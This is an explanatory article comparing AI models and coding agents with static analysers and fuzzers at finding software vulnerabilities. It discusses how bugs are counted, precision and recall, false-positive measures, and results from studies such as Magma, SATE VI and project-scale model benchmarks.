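# Comparing AI models with earlier models and existing tools at finding software vulnerabilities

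## What is compared, and how bugs are counted

AI models now find large numbers of security bugs in widely used software, and the companies that build the models usually report the result as a count. On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it said had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and limited access to about 50 organisations. Five days later, The Observer reported an objection from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. Khlaaf noted that Anthropic had published no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates, which show how often the model raised a false alarm. Outside experts could not check the company's claims because it had held the model back.

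*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic's own researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), does give some figures comparing the model with earlier Claude models. It also reports that when the researchers tested one of those earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 bugs they sent to the makers of the Firefox browser were real. Neither result fully answers Khlaaf's objection. A model can beat its predecessor and still do worse than a tool that has existed for ten years, and the 112 reports had already passed a filter, so they don't show how many wrong reports it removed. To answer the objection, a tester has to run different kinds of tool on the same code and count their results in the same way, which is awkward because the tools work so differently.

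### How each kind of tool looks for a bug

A bug is a mistake in a program. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use, for instance to crash a machine, read private data or take control. Many of the vulnerabilities in later comparisons are memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. These bugs are typical of programs written in C and C++, the languages used for most operating systems and browsers.

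Static analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep examine code without running it. They map which functions call which and where each value can go, then search that map for patterns on a list of rules. A typical rule flags any place where a number from outside the program is used as a position in memory without a check on its size. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether a given line can ever misbehave. Most tools therefore approximate and are sometimes wrong, as *Evaluating Bug Finders*, a paper on tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains. They raise false alarms if they treat doubtful paths through the code as possible, and miss bugs if they ignore those paths.

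A fuzzer runs a program on very many generated inputs and watches for failures. For FFmpeg, a library that handles much of the world's video, these inputs are millions of randomly generated video files. Modern fuzzers usually keep any input that reaches new code and vary it to reach code deeper in the program. Since a memory error often has no visible effect, testers build the program with a sanitizer such as AddressSanitizer, which adds checks around memory use and stops the program at an illegal read or write. The sanitizer then serves as an oracle, an automatic check of whether a bug is real. Anyone can repeat a crash by running the input that caused it, so false alarms are rare. However, a fuzzer cannot report a fault that its inputs never trigger, and a memory sanitizer does not detect errors such as a login check that lets the wrong person in. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old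 fault in FFmpeg that years of fuzzing had missed. It appears only when a single video frame consists of tens of thousands of slices, while frames in real video have a handful.

A language model needs a harness, the software around it that supplies code, tools, instructions and a way to test for possible bugs. Carlini and colleagues used a simple one. It places the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gives the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies a possible bug, runs the program to test for it, and repeats this as needed, adding debugging code where that helps. It then either reports that it found no bug or describes the bug and gives steps to reproduce it. Many copies run at once, each on a different file. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 on how likely it is to contain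 something interesting, and the copies start with the highest-rated files. A final copy judges whether each reported bug is real and worth attention.

The result of such a run therefore depends on both the model and the harness. AddressSanitizer, which fuzzers have relied on for years, is partly responsible for the absence of false alarms among the memory bugs. A static analyser would also look much more precise if someone wrote a test for each of its warnings and discarded the warnings whose tests failed to crash the program.

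### Three questions in one count

Accounts of a new model often fail to separate three questions: whether it is better than the last model, whether it is better than existing tools, and what it adds where people already use both. The total number of bugs the model finds is not enough to answer any of them.

Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, points out that the ability was not new, because Anthropic had credited the earlier Opus 4.6 with over 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities before it credited Mythos Preview with thousands, and that what mattered was the size of the improvement. The two totals are a poor guide to that size, because a total also grows with the number of programs searched and the money spent on searching. To isolate the model's effect, a tester changes only the model and keeps the code, the harness and the budget the same. Cloudflare, an internet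 infrastructure company that Anthropic invited to try Mythos Preview, ran it on more than fifty of its own code repositories and judged it a real step forward, but so different in kind from earlier models that a clean comparison was difficult. A harness built around an older model may indeed hold a newer one back, which is a reason to report results under more than one harness rather than to skip the comparison.

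Earlier tools also found thousands of bugs before language models were used. Adam Finney, writing for the CHERI Alliance, a group that promotes memory protection in hardware, recalls an effort funded by the US Department of Homeland Security in which the static analyser Coverity examined over 150 open-source projects, 53 of them in detail. It led developers to find and fix about 6,000 defects. This total can't be used to rank Coverity against Mythos Preview, because it covers defects of all sorts in code that few tools had searched before. But it shows that finding thousands of bugs is not by itself evidence that a tool is better than its rivals. A fair comparison requires running both tools on the same code, with each set up by someone competent.

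How much a model adds to existing tools depends on whether it finds different bugs. *Of Massive Static Analysis Data*, by the NIST researchers Delaitre, Okun and Fong, made this point about static analysers well before language models were used for this work. It names effectiveness and independence as the key concepts in choosing a tool or set of tools. A model that found fewer bugs than a fuzzer would still be well worth running alongside it if the bugs were different. There is some reason to expect models to find bugs that fuzzers miss. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and has used Mythos Preview on it, says in a post quoted in LWN's *Firefox* that the best human researchers find what fuzzers cannot largely by reasoning through source code, and that the model now does the same.

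Bugs that a model finds in long-tested software give only a partial comparison with existing tools. A new bug in FFmpeg is, almost by definition, one that earlier fuzzing missed or whose symptoms nobody followed up. But developers have already fixed the bugs that fuzzers did find, so fewer of the kind fuzzers are good at finding remain, and a fuzzer run today willseem less effective than fuzzing has been over the life of the project. The number of new bugs therefore shows a gain over past fuzzing, but not that the project could stop using fuzzers.

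### Counting the results

Each arm of a comparison is one system with its settings and budget. Every arm gets the same snapshot, which is one fixed version of the code, and returns a set of findings. A finding is one report, before anyone has removed duplicates and errors. A confirmed bug is a distinct underlying fault that has been judged real, and it counts once no matter how many findings point to it.

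Suppose a program has 100 functions. Ten of them contain one known bug each, numbered 1 to 10, and the other 90 are harmless. Arm A returns 40 findings. Twelve are correct, but they include repeats and cover only bugs 1 to 4. The 28 wrong ones fall in 18 harmless functions. Arm B returns ten findings. Eight are correct and cover bugs 2 to 7, and the two wrong ones fall in two harmless functions.

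| Measure | How to compute it | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | All reports from the arm | 40 | 10 |
| Confirmed bugs | Distinct real faults, each counted once | 4 | 6 |
| Precision | Correct findings ÷ all findings | 12/40 = 30% | 8/10 = 80% |
| False-positive share | Wrong findings ÷ all findings | 28/40 = 70% | 2/10 = 20% |
| False-positive rate | Harmless functions flagged ÷ all harmless functions | 18/90 = 20% | 2/90 = 2% |
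| Recall | Confirmed bugs ÷ bugs present | 4/10 = 40% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Unique finds | Confirmed bugs that no other arm found | 1 | 3 |
| Marginal gain | Confirmed bugs that the baseline missed, with the other arm as baseline | 1 | 3 |

Arm A has four times as many findings as arm B, and fewer confirmed bugs. The two arms share bugs 2, 3 and 4, and between them they found seven, so their overlap is 3/7, or 43%. A team that already runs B gains one bug by adding A, whereas a team that already runs A gains three by adding B. (Whether six against four is more than luck is a matter for paired statistics, which compare two arms bug by bug.)

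Unique finds and marginal gain are the same in the table only because there are two arms. Marginal gain is relative to a baseline, which can include several tools. If the team also had a fuzzer that had found bugs 5 and 6, B would add only bug 7 to what A and the fuzzer had found, while A would still add bug 1 to what B and the fuzzer had found. B would then add no more bugs than A, despite its better precision and recall. A result against one static analyser is therefore weak evidence of what a tool would add to a project that already uses three analysers and a fuzzer.

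Duplicates also distort precision. The US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software defines precision as the fraction of a tool's flaw reports that are actual flaws, so a model or tool can raise its score by reporting the same real flaw many times. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of the model its own file partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. Precision figures are not comparable between studies that remove duplicates before computing them and studies that do not.

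The two false-positive measures cause the most confusion in the table because people commonly call both "the false-positive rate". The share is the percentage of findings that are wrong, while the rate is the percentage of harmless code that is wrongly flagged. They can be far apart, as arm A's 70% and 20% are. On a program with no bugs, every finding is wrong, so the share is 100% even for an arm that flags one function in a thousand. Cloudflare found that models asked for bugs tend to report some whether or not the code has any, and that hedged guesses greatly outnumber solid findings. The company considered Mythos Preview a clear improvement, but gave no rate.

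Cloudflare also saw more false positives in projects written in memory-unsafe languages, while Carlini and colleagues say they had yet to meet a false positive in such projects. Both can be true, because a sanitizer can reject wrong reports about memory. The reports that leave the harness may therefore contain no false positives even though some of the model's initial suspicions were wrong. Anthropic had reported that its hired experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Schneier and Lie (2026) replied in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the number of false alarms in the unfiltered output was still unknown. They are right, because the 89% measures agreement on severity rather than the share of reports that were real bugs, and the 198 reports had come through a selection that favoured the most severe.

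### Why recall is usually unknown

*Measuring the Value of Static Analysis Tool Deployments* (2023), a paper from GrammaTech, which sells static analysers, calls precision easy to measure once people have sorted the true warnings from the false. That sorting can be a huge task. Delaitre and Stivalet (2015) report 3,480,195 warnings from one NIST exercise in which participants ran 14 static analysers. With that many warnings, testers can judge only a sample, but a well-drawn sample is enough to estimate precision.

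Recall is harder to measure in principle, because its denominator is the number of bugs present, including undiscovered ones, and nobody knows that number for real software. *Evaluating Bug Finders* says a good test program would need enough bugs for meaningful statistics, a full list of them, and a resemblance to real software. The paper calls test cases with all three properties out of reach. Ordinary production code has plenty of bugs but no list of them. Older versions of real programs come with a public list of vulnerabilities found later, but it is usually short. Artificial test programs have many bugs and a complete list, but they bear little resemblance to what developers write.

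One workaround is to plant known bugs in real code, as *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* proposed for NIST's next exercise. In the results NIST (2023) reported, the tools found planted and existing bugs at different rates, so a model or tool's recall on planted bugs may not predict its recall on existing ones.

Another is to use a pooled ground truth, a list made by merging and checking all the arms' reports. In the example, the pool would hold seven bugs, since neither arm found bugs 8, 9 and 10. Against this pool, arm A's recall rises from 40% to 57% and arm B's from 60% to 86%. Both figures are too high by the same factor, so B still finds one and a half times as many bugs as A. A pool can therefore show which arm found more bugs, but not how many either arm missed. If a third arm later reported bug 8, the pool would grow to eight and the recall of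 both earlier arms would drop.

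## The existing baseline: static analysers and fuzzers on the same C and C++ programs

Testers can also get a list of real bugs by putting back ones that developers have already fixed. Magma, a collection of test programs for fuzzers, contains 112 publicly reported bugs restored to newer versions of seven open-source projects, including the cryptographic library OpenSSL, the database SQLite and the programming language PHP. Restoring old bugs also brings back the kind that fuzzers are good at finding, which are now scarce in code that has been fuzzed for a long time.

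In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) ran fuzzers and static analysers on Magma, in what they describe as the first systematic comparison of the two. They did not test any language models, but their results give some idea of the performance a model has to beat.

### Five analysers and thirteen fuzzers on 112 bugs

The five static analysers differ a good deal in sophistication. Flawfinder flags calls to functions with a history of causing vulnerabilities, such as those that copy memory, even if the surrounding code makes the call safe. Semgrep also matches patterns but takes some account of the language's structure. CodeQL, Infer and Clang Static Analyzer analyse what the program does. The researchers switched on every security rule in each tool and, where they could, switched off checks of coding style.

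Each of the 13 fuzzers ran ten times on each program, for 48 hours each time, because a fuzzer's random choices make every run different. Magma places a marker at each bug to record when an input triggers it, so every bug a fuzzer triggered was detected. The researchers removed these markers before running the static analysers.

Scoring the analysers was harder, because a warning gives little more than a line number and a type of weakness. At first the researchers matched warnings to bugs automatically, by checking whether the type of weakness was the same as, or similar to, the expected one. This made the two kinds of tool look about equal. The best fuzzer, AFL++, found 37 bugs and the best analyser, CodeQL, found 31. Together, the fuzzers found 43 and the analysers 40.

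Two of the researchers then read the 424 warnings in functions where Magma had restored a bug and judged whether each described the bug well enough for a code reviewer to identify it. Only 35 did, covering 12 bugs. CodeQL's total fell from 31 to 8 and Flawfinder's from 21 to 5. The right-hand column below combines those 12 bugs with the fuzzers' 43.

| Magma bugs | Automatic matching | After the manual check |
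|---|---|---|
| Found only by fuzzers | 33 | 41 |
| Found only by static analysers | 30 | 10 |
| Found by both | 10 | 2 |
| Found by neither | 39 | 59 |
| Overlap | 10/73 = 14% | 2/53 = 4% |

After the manual check, fuzzers and analysers still find largely different bugs, but they no longer look equally effective. For a project that already runs all the fuzzers, the number of additional bugs found by adding all five analysers drops from 30 to 10. Scoring a language model by automatic matching risks an error of the same size.

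The fuzzers mostly found the same bugs as each other. AFL++ alone found 37 of their 43, so a tester who runs one good fuzzer misses few bugs by leaving out the other twelve. Of the ten bugs that only analysers identified, six were in code that no fuzzer reached. The fuzzers reached the code containing the other four, but never with an input that triggered the bug.

### False alarms and the cost of setting up

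The analysers produced 44,332 warnings on the seven programs, 25,106 of them from Flawfinder and 13,092 from CodeQL. Even under the generous automatic matching, only 0.24% of CodeQL's warnings corresponded to a Magma bug. The other 99.76% were not necessarily false, because the programs may well contain bugs that are not on Magma's list. Hassler and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how many warnings were wrong, yet they conclude that all the analysers exceed the 15–20% rate of false alarms that developers will accept. This is probably true, but their data do not establish it, because they read only warnings located near known bugs and checked only whether each described the known bug.

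A random sample of a few hundred warnings would have answered the question for about the same effort as the manual check, which took each of the two researchers some twenty hours. In *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026), a review of 360 randomly chosen scanner findings put the false-positive share at 22.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.6% to 27.6%. (The researchers had already filtered the findings and removed duplicates, so the raw share may have been higher.)

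Flawfinder and Semgrep run directly on source code. The other three analysers have to observe the program being built, which Hassler and colleagues found straightforward. Fuzzing takes more work to set up. Someone must build the program with a special compiler and write an entry point, which is code that passes the generated inputs to the part of the program under test. (Fuzzing specialists call this a harness, but it is different from the harness around a language model.) Writing this entry point takes time and knowledge of the project.

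The researchers did not time any of this work, so the cost of engineers' wages, which would far exceed that of electricity, is unknown. They estimated the electricity at 0.4 cents per bug for CodeQL and 58.5 cents for AFL++. CodeQL's figure is based on the 31 automatically matched bugs, and would be about 1.5 cents if based on the 8 confirmed ones.

Shen, Pillai and colleagues (2023), in *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects*, ran CodeQL on open-source software for embedded devices, and its automatic build step failed on 71% of the projects. Writing a build script by hand took 45 to 60 minutes per project, and they managed it for only 156 of the 258. Setting up a static analyser can therefore be harder than it was on Magma's seven well-kept projects.

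### Planted bugs and scoring rules

NIST's sixth Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE VI) tested tools on both planted and existing bugs in the same program. Most of the tool makers ran their own products, in 2018 and 2019, and NIST's team judged the warnings. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) gives results for an old version of Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic. It had 49 known bugs, and NIST planted 26 more. Tools that found any bugs had an average recall of 9% on the existing bugs and 29% on the planted ones.

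The ranking of the tools changed as well. NIST gives the tools letters instead of names. Tool F found 42% of the planted bugs, more than any other tool, but only one of the 49 existing bugs. Tool C was the best on existing bugs, with 18%, and found 31% of the planted ones. A buyer who had tested only with planted bugs would have chosen F. (NIST warns against using the exposition to choose tools at all, partly because results on one program may not carry over to another.)

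One likely reason is that many of the planted bugs were too easy. NIST rated ten of the 26 as simple, against six of the 49 existing bugs. Another nine followed a single pattern that an analyser could hardly distinguish from valid code, so the planted set also had too many bugs that were nearly impossible to find. For buffer errors, a common type of memory-safety bug, however, the tools found planted and existing bugs at similar average rates.

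Wholly artificial programs can be even more misleading. In an earlier study on the Juliet suite, a large set of small programs written to contain bugs, Infer detected an average of 79% of bugs across four categories, whereas it identified 2 of 112 in the manual check on Magma.

In SATE VI, NIST also gave the tools a fixed version of the buggy code. A tool's discrimination rate is the share of bugs that it flags in the buggy version and no longer flags in the fixed version. Tool D found 13 of Wireshark's 75 bugs but still flagged six of them after the fix, which suggests that it was matching suspicious-looking code and had not identified the fault. The same measure would suit tests of language models, since Cloudflare found that they tend to report bugs whether or not there are any.

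The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested five free analysers and one commercial one on 192 known vulnerabilities in 27 programs. This study, from the Technical University of Munich, is not independent of the later one by Hassler and colleagues, because Lipp worked on both and 111 of the 192 vulnerabilities come from Magma.

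Under the loosest of four scoring rules, a tool was credited with finding a vulnerability if it flagged any affected function for any reason. Under the strictest, it had to flag every affected function and name the right class of vulnerability. The best single tool, the commercial one, missed 47% of the vulnerabilities under the loosest rule and 80% under the strictest.

Combining tools helped, but the best combination still missed 30% of the vulnerabilities under the loosest rule and 69% under the strictest. Under the loosest rule, it found 34 more vulnerabilities than the best single tool, but it also flagged another 15% of all the functions in the test programs, or roughly 8,000 more functions for someone to read.

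These detection rates are probably too high, since nobody read the warnings to see whether they described the bugs. CodeQL, however, had produced no results on Binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs, after more than two weeks, so the researchers counted all 59 vulnerabilities there as missed, which lowers its score. That is fair to a user who needs to scan Binutils, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well CodeQL detects bugs in code it can process.

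### Ninety thousand CodeQL alerts

The raw output of a static analyser on a large project can be enormous. At the Black Hat Europe conference in 2025, Kosman, in *Flaw And Order*, reported the number of CodeQL alerts on four well-known projects:

| Project | CodeQL alerts |
|---|---|
| curl (data transfer) | 929 |
| Redis (database) | 6,409 |
| Linux kernel | 36,361 |
| FFmpeg (video) | 46,589 |
| Total | 90,288 |

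Kosman estimated that one person would need about two years to review all the alerts at three minutes each. Kosman works for CyberArk, a security company, and was presenting a tool that uses a language model to filter such alerts.

Nobody had checked most of these alerts, so the counts show how many there are to review but not how many are false positives. Kosman (2025) concedes in *Vulnhalla*, a written account of the same work, that the number of real issues is hard to know without years of review. Kosman also reports a "false positive reduction" of up to 96% for some rules. This figure is the share of alerts that the language model discarded, and Kosman describes no check on whether those alerts were false.

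The counts also do not represent CodeQL's default settings. Kosman selected rules for issues that would be critical if real, but did not list all the rules behind the four totals. The abstract for *Find the Needle in the Haystack*, a talk on the same technique at the BSidesTLV security conference, refers to CodeQL's "built-in queries" and gives higher figures of over 6,800 for Redis and over 51,000 for FFmpeg.

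CodeQL can produce far fewer warnings than this. When Shen and colleagues used its standard GitHub setup, it produced 471 warnings on the projects where it ran, and none on more than half of those projects. They checked 160 of the warnings, from projects with fewer than 20 each, and 154 were correct. When they used a slightly adapted version of CodeQL's largest security rule set, with their own build scripts, 34% of the 1,577 results they checked were false. The two samples cover different projects, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. But a fifth of the rules produced more than 60% of the false alarms, so someone who knew the tool could have removed most of them by switching off a few rules.

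### Weak and strong baselines

"Existing tools" can therefore mean very different things, and a developer who wants a language model to look good can choose a weak baseline in several ways. With static analysers, the weak choice depends on whether the test measures precision or recall. Switching on every rule, as Hassler and colleagues did, favours recall but produces so many warnings that almost any model will look precise by comparison. A small default rule set is more precise but misses more, so a model will look better on recall. A fair test would include both settings, or at least the one a competent user would choose for the purpose.

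A fuzzer's results depend heavily on its entry points. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* discusses GStreamer, a multimedia framework that Google's free OSS-Fuzz service had fuzzed for seven years. In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub, which also develops CodeQL, found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. GStreamer had only two active entry points, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, and they reached about 19% of its code. If a language model finds a bug in the rest of the code, that shows the project needed more entry points, which an engineer could have written. A bug in code that fuzzers have run millions of times is much better evidence that the model can do something fuzzers can't.

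Running time also affects how many bugs a fuzzer finds. Hassler and colleagues expect a steady gain in bugs to require exponentially more fuzzing, so doubling a 48-hour run would probably add little. A run of only an hour or two could still miss many bugs that a normal user's fuzzer would find. AFL++'s 37 bugs include every bug found in at least one of its ten trials, so a single trial would usually find fewer.

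Testers sometimes borrow a baseline from another study instead of running the existing tools themselves. *Revelio* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that looks for memory-safety bugs, compares the agent's detection rate of about 70% on its own benchmark with AFL++'s rate of one third on Magma. The two benchmarks contain different programs and bugs, so the gap could reflect an easier benchmark as much as a better tool. Borrowed results for static analysers are no more reliable. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 static security analysers and found that researchers had evaluated nearly all of them on custom benchmarks.

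Even on the same code, whether a language model outperforms existing tools depends on whether the tools are scored individually or together. Suppose a model found 45 of Magma's 112 bugs. It would beat AFL++, which found 37, but not the fuzzers and analysers combined, which found 53. For a team that already runs all of these tools, the model would add only those of its 45 bugs that are among the 59 the tools all missed.

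## Language models and static analysers on the same projects

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran language models and static analysers on the same whole projects, first to look for known bugs and then to search current code. The researchers work at Chinese universities, so they were not testing their own product.

The comparison covered eleven tools. Four are static analysers: CodeQL, Semgrep, Clang Static Analyzer (for C and C++) and SpotBugs (for Java). Two are coding agents, which let a model read files and run commands: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other five are research tools that use a language model within a fixed analysis procedure.

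### 265 known bugs, then current code

The known bugs come from public collections and belong to eight types. The 110 in C and C++ are all memory-handling errors. The 155 in Java include path traversal, which lets an outsider reach files they should not have access to, and several ways of inserting commands into a program's input. A hundred of the 265 are leaks, in which a program fails to release memory or another resource, and these are often less serious than the rest. The researchers enabled only the analysers' rules for these eight types, and counted a bug as found if a tool reported the faulty point in the code.

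The second test used 24 current projects or parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel. Nobody knows how many bugs these contain, so the test measures false positives but not recall. The table combines both tests for the agents and the static analysers, with totals summed from the study's separate results for each type of bug and each project.

| Arm | Known bugs found | Findings checked in current code | Judged real | False-positive share |
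|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 192 of 265 (72%) | 131 | 28 | 79% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 165 of 265 (62%) | 44 | 35 | 20% |
| CodeQL | 37 of 265 (14%) | 829 | 125 | 85% |
| SpotBugs (Java only) | 23 of 155 (15%) | 631 | 87 | 86% |
| Clang Static Analyzer (C and C++ only) | 0 of 110 | 345 | 50 | 86% |
| Semgrep | 7 of 215 (3%) | 369 | 24 | 93% |

On the known bugs, the agents did far better than the analysers. The model-based tools also found most of the bugs that the analysers found, so a team already using model-based tools would have gained little from adding CodeQL. By contrast, fuzzers and static analysers found almost entirely different bugs from each other on Magma.

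Much of CodeQL's deficit came from missing information. Large projects often use their own functions to allocate and release memory, and an analyser that doesn't recognise these functions can't tell when memory has leaked. The researchers gave four of the tools a complete list of these functions and repeated the test on 50 memory leaks. CodeQL then found 28 of the leaks, up from 3, while Codex went from 34 to 45 and Claude Code from 40 to 48. Few users would have such a complete list, but a team that has configured CodeQL for its own code will probably gain less from a model than the table suggests.

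The harness mattered even more. RepoAudit, one of the research tools, found 2 of the 110 C and C++ bugs with GPT-5.4, while Codex found 66 with the same model. RepoAudit asks the model to describe paths through the code in a set format and then applies fixed rules to the answers, which were often incomplete or unreadable to the next step. A newer model did not rescue such designs. IRIS, which uses a model to tell CodeQL what to look for and then to filter the alerts, found 43 of 105 bugs with GPT-4 and only 33 with GPT-5.4, though it also raised fewer false alarms. (The researchers ran each setup once, so some of this difference may be chance.)

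The results on current code differ from the results on known bugs. Reviewers judged 125 of CodeQL's checked findings to be real, more than three times as many as Codex's. Several findings may describe the same bug, and nobody graded their severity. A single project, the multimedia framework GPAC, accounts for 72 of them. Even so, the agents missed most of the real faults in this code. Codex reported fewer than two findings per project and may have stopped searching too early.

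The models may also have had an advantage on the known bugs, because descriptions and fixes for them were public before the models were trained. Li and colleagues turned off internet search and saw no sign in the logs that the agents were relying on these records. The agents therefore probably didn't look up the answers, but a model can benefit from what it has memorised without the logs showing it.

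Codex's false-positive share of 20% may be too low, because Codex labelled its own findings. It labelled all 6,442 findings that the researchers sampled from the eleven tools. The researchers then checked 621 of the labels by hand and agreed with 94% of them. For each tool on each project, they checked up to five findings labelled real and up to five labelled false, which should have included all 44 of Codex's findings. But they report the accuracy only for all tools together, so readers can't tell whether Codex labelled its own findings more leniently.

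### Why the tools were wrong, and what they cost

Li and colleagues also sorted 5,896 false positives by cause, again mostly using Codex. In 63% of them, the tool had mistaken a harmless operation for a dangerous one. In another 15%, it had not followed the code through enough functions. IRIS with GPT-4 produced nearly a third of the false positives, so these overall percentages are weak evidence about any other tool.

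CodeQL's most common error was not following the code far enough, which accounted for 36% of its errors and 19% of Claude Code's. In one case, Claude Code reported that a function in the Linux kernel could fail without releasing memory, but the function that calls it releases the memory. Another model treated two versions of a function in the text editor Vim, written for different operating systems, as if both could be in the same program.

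Some of the analysers' errors would be easy to prevent. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings about missing checks in GPAC, but 4,827 of them were for calls to functions that never return an empty result and so don't need the check. Someone who knew GPAC could have switched off the warning for those functions.

Codex cost an average of $5.38 per project and Claude Code $9.67, and both took about a quarter of an hour. CodeQL took 21 minutes, with no model to pay for. Claude Code was cheaper per finding, at $1.77 against $2.93. Per finding judged real, it was more than twice as expensive, at about $8.30 against $3.70. (Some of the research tools cost far more. RepoAudit with an older Claude model averaged $173 per project.)

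Claude Code's 131 findings cost $232 in model fees, and checking them would cost more. The researchers spent over 150 hours working out why 355 warnings were wrong, or about 25 minutes per warning. At that speed, one person would need about 55 hours to review the 131 findings.

### Fifteen scanners on deliberately vulnerable applications

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compared 15 scanners on 26 small, deliberately vulnerable Python web applications made for teaching and hacking competitions. One of the scanners comes from Kolega.Dev, where Pellew and Raza work. Three are static analysers with default settings, and ten are general-purpose models that all received the same prompt and could search files and run commands. The last is an open-source auditing agent from GitHub.

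Pellew and Raza labelled 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps by hand. Traps are pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. One trap is a login function that passes a user's input to a database library. It looks vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a database command, but the library makes the input harmless. A finding counts as correct if it gives the right file, an accepted type of weakness and a line within ten lines of the labelled code. Every other finding counts as false.

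They rank the scanners by a score called F3, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F3 = 10*PR* ÷ (9*P* + *R*)

This gives recall nine times the weight of precision. The more common F1 score, 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), weights them equally. Both scores appear below on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 38.8% | 80.9% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
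| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (best general-purpose model) | 78.5% | 49.8% | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Semgrep | 20.5% | 17.5% | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Snyk Code | 28.2% | 16.7% | 21.0 | 17.4 |
| SonarQube | 61.1% | 6.5% | 11.8 | 7.1 |

Kolega.Dev comes first on F3 but sixth on F1, behind five general-purpose models. Pellew and Raza defend F3 by arguing that a missed vulnerability can lead to a breach, whereas a false alarm only takes up an analyst's time. Based on the table, Kolega.Dev found about 210 more vulnerabilities than Sonnet 4.6 and raised about 770 more false alarms, or between three and four for each extra vulnerability. That ratio might be acceptable to a bank but not to a small team with no security staff.

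All ten general-purpose models beat all three static analysers on both scores. This result matters more than Kolega.Dev's own score because the company makes none of these thirteen scanners. However, the test favoured the models, because the applications have been on GitHub for years, often with published solutions. Pellew and Raza argue that the traps guard against memorised answers, because knowing that a file is vulnerable doesn't help a model avoid flagging the safe code in it. But a model that had memorised the exact vulnerability could easily avoid the traps.

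The applications also have unusually many bugs, 676 in about 20,000 lines. A margin of ten lines on either side of each bug could cover up to 70% of the code, so a finding in the right file often counts as correct as long as it names a plausible type of weakness. The same scanner would probably be much less precise on ordinary software, which has far fewer bugs.

Some of the scores also reflect failed runs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 19 of the 26 applications, and the scoring counts every vulnerability in the other seven as missed. Its F3 of 47.7, below Sonnet 4.6's, therefore fairly measures how useful it was in this setup, but not how well it recognises vulnerabilities.

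### Two tests of older models

Two tests from 2025 used models that newer ones have since replaced, so their scores do not show what current language models can do. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 against SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code on ten C# projects with 63 vulnerabilities. Each project had at most 5,317 characters of code, about two or three pages. Each whole project fitted into one prompt, so the models did not have to select which code to examine.

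The models had average F1 scores of 75 to 80, compared with 26 to 55 for the analysers. Gnieciak and Szandala also report higher average precision for GPT-4.1 than for CodeQL (76% against 63%), but this depends on their computing precision separately for each project and entering a zero wherever a tool reported nothing. Over all ten projects together, CodeQL was more precise, with 21 of its 26 findings correct (81%) compared with 55 of 74 for GPT-4.1 (74%), although GPT-4.1 found far more of the vulnerabilities.

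Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a more realistic test, on 11 Python web applications with over 800,000 lines of code. Semgrep, the company that makes the analyser of the same name, had its researchers review all 445 findings by hand. Claude Code, then running Claude Sonnet 4, found 46 real vulnerabilities with a precision of 14%. Codex, running o4-mini, found 21 with a precision of 18%. (The company calls these percentages "true positive rates", a term that usually means recall.)

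The test included no static analyser, so it can't show which kind of tool was better. Claude Code's precision varied with the type of bug. It was right in 22% of its reports that a user could reach someone else's data, but in only 5% of its reports of SQL injection, which requires following input through many functions to detect. Results also varied between runs of the same prompt, which produced 3, then 6, then 11 findings on one application.

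### Building the list of bugs from the tools' own reports

*Benchmarking Endor Labs AI SAST* (Johnson and Durieux, 2026) compares Endor Labs' tool with four static analysers and two models given only a prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The comparison covers eight open-source projects in six languages and uses a pooled ground truth. Johnson and Durieux work for Endor Labs, which sells the tool. The tool maps how the code fits together and has a language model examine the parts that look interesting.

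The company's researchers built and used the pool in five steps:

1. They ran every arm on the projects, with several runs for each AI tool.
2. They put all the correct findings into one list.
3. They merged duplicates by hand, so that each bug appeared once.
4. They added bugs that they had found by reading the code themselves, and verified every entry.
5. They scored each arm against the list, leaving out projects in languages that the arm does not support.

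Endor Labs' tool found 192 of the bugs, a recall of 43.5%, which implies about 440 bugs in total. It found 2.6 times as many as Claude and 3.5 times as many as Codex. It also found 63 bugs that no other tool did, compared with 18 for Claude, the next highest. The company reports a precision of 72% for Claude and 86% for Codex but gives none for its own tool in the text. The tool's recall and F1 score of 46.5 imply a precision of about 50%, so roughly half of its findings were wrong.

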